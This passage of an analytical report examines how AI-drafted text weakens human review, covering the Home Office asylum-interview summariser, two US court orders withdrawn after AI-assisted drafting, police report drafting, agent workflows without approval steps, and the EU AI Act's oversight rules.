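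The pilot also did not test whether caseworkers catch bad summaries. Technical specialists, who also assess the quality of decisions, read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they considered inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. In the earlier formula for review, removing those summaries cut *e*, the share of wrong drafts, to nearly zero, so the pilot gave no estimate of *d*, the share of wrong drafts that caseworkers would correct.

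Because of the same screening, the finding on decision quality applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions, found similar results in both groups, and concluded that the tool had not affected quality. It did not publish the sample size or the scores.

Of the 26 users who answered the survey, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries that passed the screening. In 11 interviews, nobody thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but the shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment often underestimated how much a summary had affected them. The designers left transcript references out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source.

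### After the tool's launch

The summariser began operating on 27 April 2026. A member of Parliament had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. He did not mention any screening of individual summaries.

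This rule is a safeguard if caseworkers follow it, because they will see facts in the transcript that the summary leaves out. But they work under pressure to read quickly. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes conditions in 2025, before the summariser's launch. Managers had raised productivity targets in July, and 84% of the decision-makers who answered a survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. People typically left the job after about 11 months. Quality checks were also weak. When senior caseworkers reviewed the specialists' assessments of decisions, only 38% of the results were satisfactory.

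The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, disputes that the reading rule is enough. In its June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the group objects that the tool shapes what a caseworker sees before the decision, and that a human signature at the end does not undo this. It adds that caseworkers don't have to verify the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with Norris's answer, since caseworkers can read both documents without comparing them.

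Its other main objection is that applicants can't see or correct the summary and aren't told that it exists. Applicants are the people most likely to notice if the summary leaves out a threat or an arrest. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, calls for the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. It also cites a legal opinion the group commissioned, which says the Home Office's approach is probably unlawful. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its findings come from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and official disclosures.

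Those disclosures include a check on live summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists sampled 203 between April and July 2026 and failed 22%. They then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, about 15% of the original sample.

Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists may have used a different standard. According to Illingworth, a live summary fails if reviewers consider it useless for getting to know the case or score it low for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for low relevance alone. The failure rate could therefore miss some serious omissions. It could also include summaries that were merely unhelpful, so the increase doesn't establish that the tool got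 worse.

The Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months. That estimate looks high, because Tuckett put the backlog of claims awaiting a first decision at about 58,500 in October 2025, and it fell below 50,000 the next month. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 1%. Either way, the Home Office went from checking every summary in the pilot to checking very few.

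Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in those four months. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were unfit for use, about 3,000 should have been reported. Caseworkers may have overlooked the faults, or noticed them but had no time to report them.

Across the asylum system, the Open Rights Group found that monthly first decisions had fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Many other things affect both numbers, so they are poor evidence that the summariser slowed anyone down, but they also don't support any claim by ministers that it sped the system up. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the borders inspector is considering an investigation.

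### Court orders that missed their review

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. In both cases, the court had published a text that should have gone through further review.

Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that had been drafted with the help of AI. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write it. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several rounds of review, including citation checks, but this early draft had missed that review. The court replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

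The other was a decision by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without authorisation, and that the decision was released through "human error". Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the faults that the defendants' lawyers had found: statements that the defendants said they had never made, quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, and wrong outcomes for some of those cases.

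These cases are weaker evidence of displacement than they seem. Both judges described a mistake in procedure, and neither had decided that AI made review unnecessary. A chambers could publish the wrong file without using AI. Fluent AI text may make this mistake easier, because a model's draft can look finished when a person's early draft would often have visible gaps. But the letters don't establish that anyone mistook the drafts for final versions because of how they read.

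It is also unclear whether the errors changed either result. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in August and again refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit. The false quotations may not have influenced his conclusion, but the unchanged outcome is only modest evidence of that, because he was reviewing a ruling he had already published.

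Both judges responded by adding human review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Neals banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI and introduced several levels of review. Wingate's printouts address displacement particularly directly because they put the sources back in front of the reviewer.

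The parties' lawyers caught the errors because they could read the orders and knew what their clients had said. Asylum applicants have no chance to check the summaries of their interviews in this way.

Two withdrawn orders don't show how common such errors are. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew anecdotally of judges acting on suspected AI problems in lawyers' and litigants' filings, but did not systematically track them nationally. In interim guidance dated 31 July 2025, after both faulty rulings, it told court staff to verify all AI output independently.

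### Police reports and the first draft

A police report is normally an officer's own account of an incident. Axon, an American maker of body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that uses a language model to draft the report from the camera's audio. The officer then edits and signs it. Because the model writes first, the officer may skip the step of recalling the incident independently. A draft based on audio will also tend to leave out anything that nobody said aloud, such as a gesture.

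Once the officer has edited the text, a defence lawyer can't tell from the final report which words came from the model. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. A lawyer can then compare the two versions with the recording. This can reveal an error that the officer left in, but not what the officer would have written without the draft.

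### Automations with no approval step

Companies can also build a workflow without a human step from the start. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 publicly shared workflows for n8n, a platform where users connect language models to email, databases and other services. They traced whether the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending a message, and what came in between.

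| Path from the model's output | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches an outside action through automatic rules or checks | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Reaches an outside action directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Passes through a human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.20% |

Only about 4% of the 4,268 workflows whose output could lead to an outside action had an explicit human step. The automatic checks in the others do not replace a reviewer. In one workflow that Tang and colleagues describe, a model extracts the amounts from invoices, and automatic steps then repair the format, remove duplicates and compare the result with a database. If the model misreads an amount on a new invoice, the figure could pass all these checks, because none of them compares it with the original document. A person decides ambiguous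 cases in that workflow, but a misread amount may not look ambiguous.

The 4% figure probably understates human involvement. The researchers counted a human step only if the workflow contained an explicit approval mechanism, but an outside action could be a message to a colleague who then decides what to do. In one of their examples, the workflow saves a reply as an email draft for someone to send. Many of the shared workflows are demonstrations, and companies might adapt them before using them.

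More importantly, a workflow with no human step may automate a task that an employee used to check, or one that nobody did before. To tell whether the automation displaced a human check, researchers would need to know how the business handled the task earlier. The study is good evidence of how people design these automations, and it suggests that approval steps are uncommon unless someone deliberately adds them.

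### A general model in place of a trained classifier

There is little evidence that language models have displaced specialised tools. It is hard to find a documented case of an organisation dropping a validated risk score, or a second reader of medical images, because a language model was available. This may still happen unreported, since an organisation has little reason to announce such a change, and once it stops running the old tool, it no longer has the results that would reveal a loss.

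The closest evidence comes from *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two types of tool at sorting what medical students said to a simulated patient into 12 categories. The researchers trained small language classifiers, including BERT, on examples that medical experts had labelled. They gave general models such as GPT-4o only written instructions. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect).

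| What the student said | Share of the data | Trained BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine background question | 54.2% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Question about the details of a symptom | 21.8% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Logically organised diagnostic question | 8.5% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Question that tests a possible cause of the disease | Under 3% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Check that the student had understood the patient | Under 3% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
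| Repeated question | Under 3% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

A team that replaced its trained classifier with GPT-4o would have done worse on all the common categories. It would have done slightly better on some rare ones, where the classifier had hardly any training examples, but neither tool was reliable on those.

The comparison favoured the small classifiers because they had learned from the experts' labels and the general models had not. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a current model might close much of the gap. The trained classifiers may also be less accurate on new cases than on the ones used to validate them. A refined version agreed with the experts at above 0.83 on the common categories in the data used to develop it, but at only 0.63 on routine background questions in a sample from the following week.

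Li and colleagues also tested having a general model do the expert's part of the work. Their refined classifier labelled 500 new statements and flagged 44 because it was unsure or had chosen a rare category. Overall agreement was 0.62 with the classifier alone, stayed at 0.62 when GPT-4o decided the flagged cases, and rose to 0.66 when they were decided by an expert who could see GPT-4o's suggestions. The expert needed about 45 minutes. The gain and the sample are both small, but a team that dropped the expert to save time would have lost that gain.

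The classifier could flag uncertain cases because it gave a probability with each label. If a clinic replaces such a tool with a model that returns only "urgent" or "routine", it loses the probabilities it could use to decide which messages a nurse should read. The clinic could ask the new model how confident it is, but would have to test whether its answers are useful.

### Cause and frequency

A single case record can prove that a failure is possible. The withdrawn orders prove that AI-assisted text with false quotations can get through a federal judge's chambers and onto the public record. The judges also confirmed that staff used AI and that the texts were released in error, which establishes the sequence of events.

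Proving that the draft caused a bad decision is harder. In asylum casework, for example, decisions were often poor before the summariser was introduced. The Home Office aims for at least 75% of decisions to receive one of the top two quality scores. In the year to October 2025, the proportion was 54% by the inspectors' calculation and 62% by the department's own. Specialists who examined 47 decisions to grant asylum that summer found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. If a caseworker now overlooks an important fact, the cause may be the summary, a rushed interview or poor training.

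Better records would narrow down the possible explanations. Suppose an applicant describes an arrest on page 31 of the transcript, the summary omits it, and the refusal letter states that the applicant was never arrested. If the Home Office had kept the summary and a log showing that the caseworker never opened page 31, displacement would be a convincing explanation. Without the log, an investigator couldn't tell whether the caseworker skipped the page or read it and forgot. Even with both records, the investigator would need a comparison group to find out how often caseworkers skipped pages before they had summaries.

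Estimating how often failures occur requires a count of all cases, including those without failures. The known failures are also a biased sample, because people find errors mainly where someone outside the process, such as a securities defendant with a law firm, can see the output and has a reason to object. The sample of 203 summaries is more useful for estimating a rate, because specialists examined summaries whether or not anyone had complained. But the estimate is reliable only if they selected the summaries at random, and it measures faulty drafts, not faulty decisions.

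### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and disregard or reverse that output. High-risk uses include helping authorities examine asylum claims and helping judges research and apply the law. The Act would not govern the Home Office's use of its tool in Britain or the use of such a tool in an American judge's chambers.

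A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as asylum and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Awareness is a modest requirement, given the experiments. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible, and Qazi's doctors had taken a course on evaluating a model's output, yet both groups still followed wrong advice. An authority could train its staff about automation bias without learning whether they catch faulty summaries. A stronger test of effective oversight would be to put known errors into a few summaries, measure how many the staff find, and correct the summaries before anyone decides the claims.

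The Act also has an exception for some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, provided they don't pose a significant risk or profile people. A supplier might argue that a summariser falls under this exception because it doesn't recommend a decision. Whether that argument is sound depends partly on whether the official still reads the transcript.
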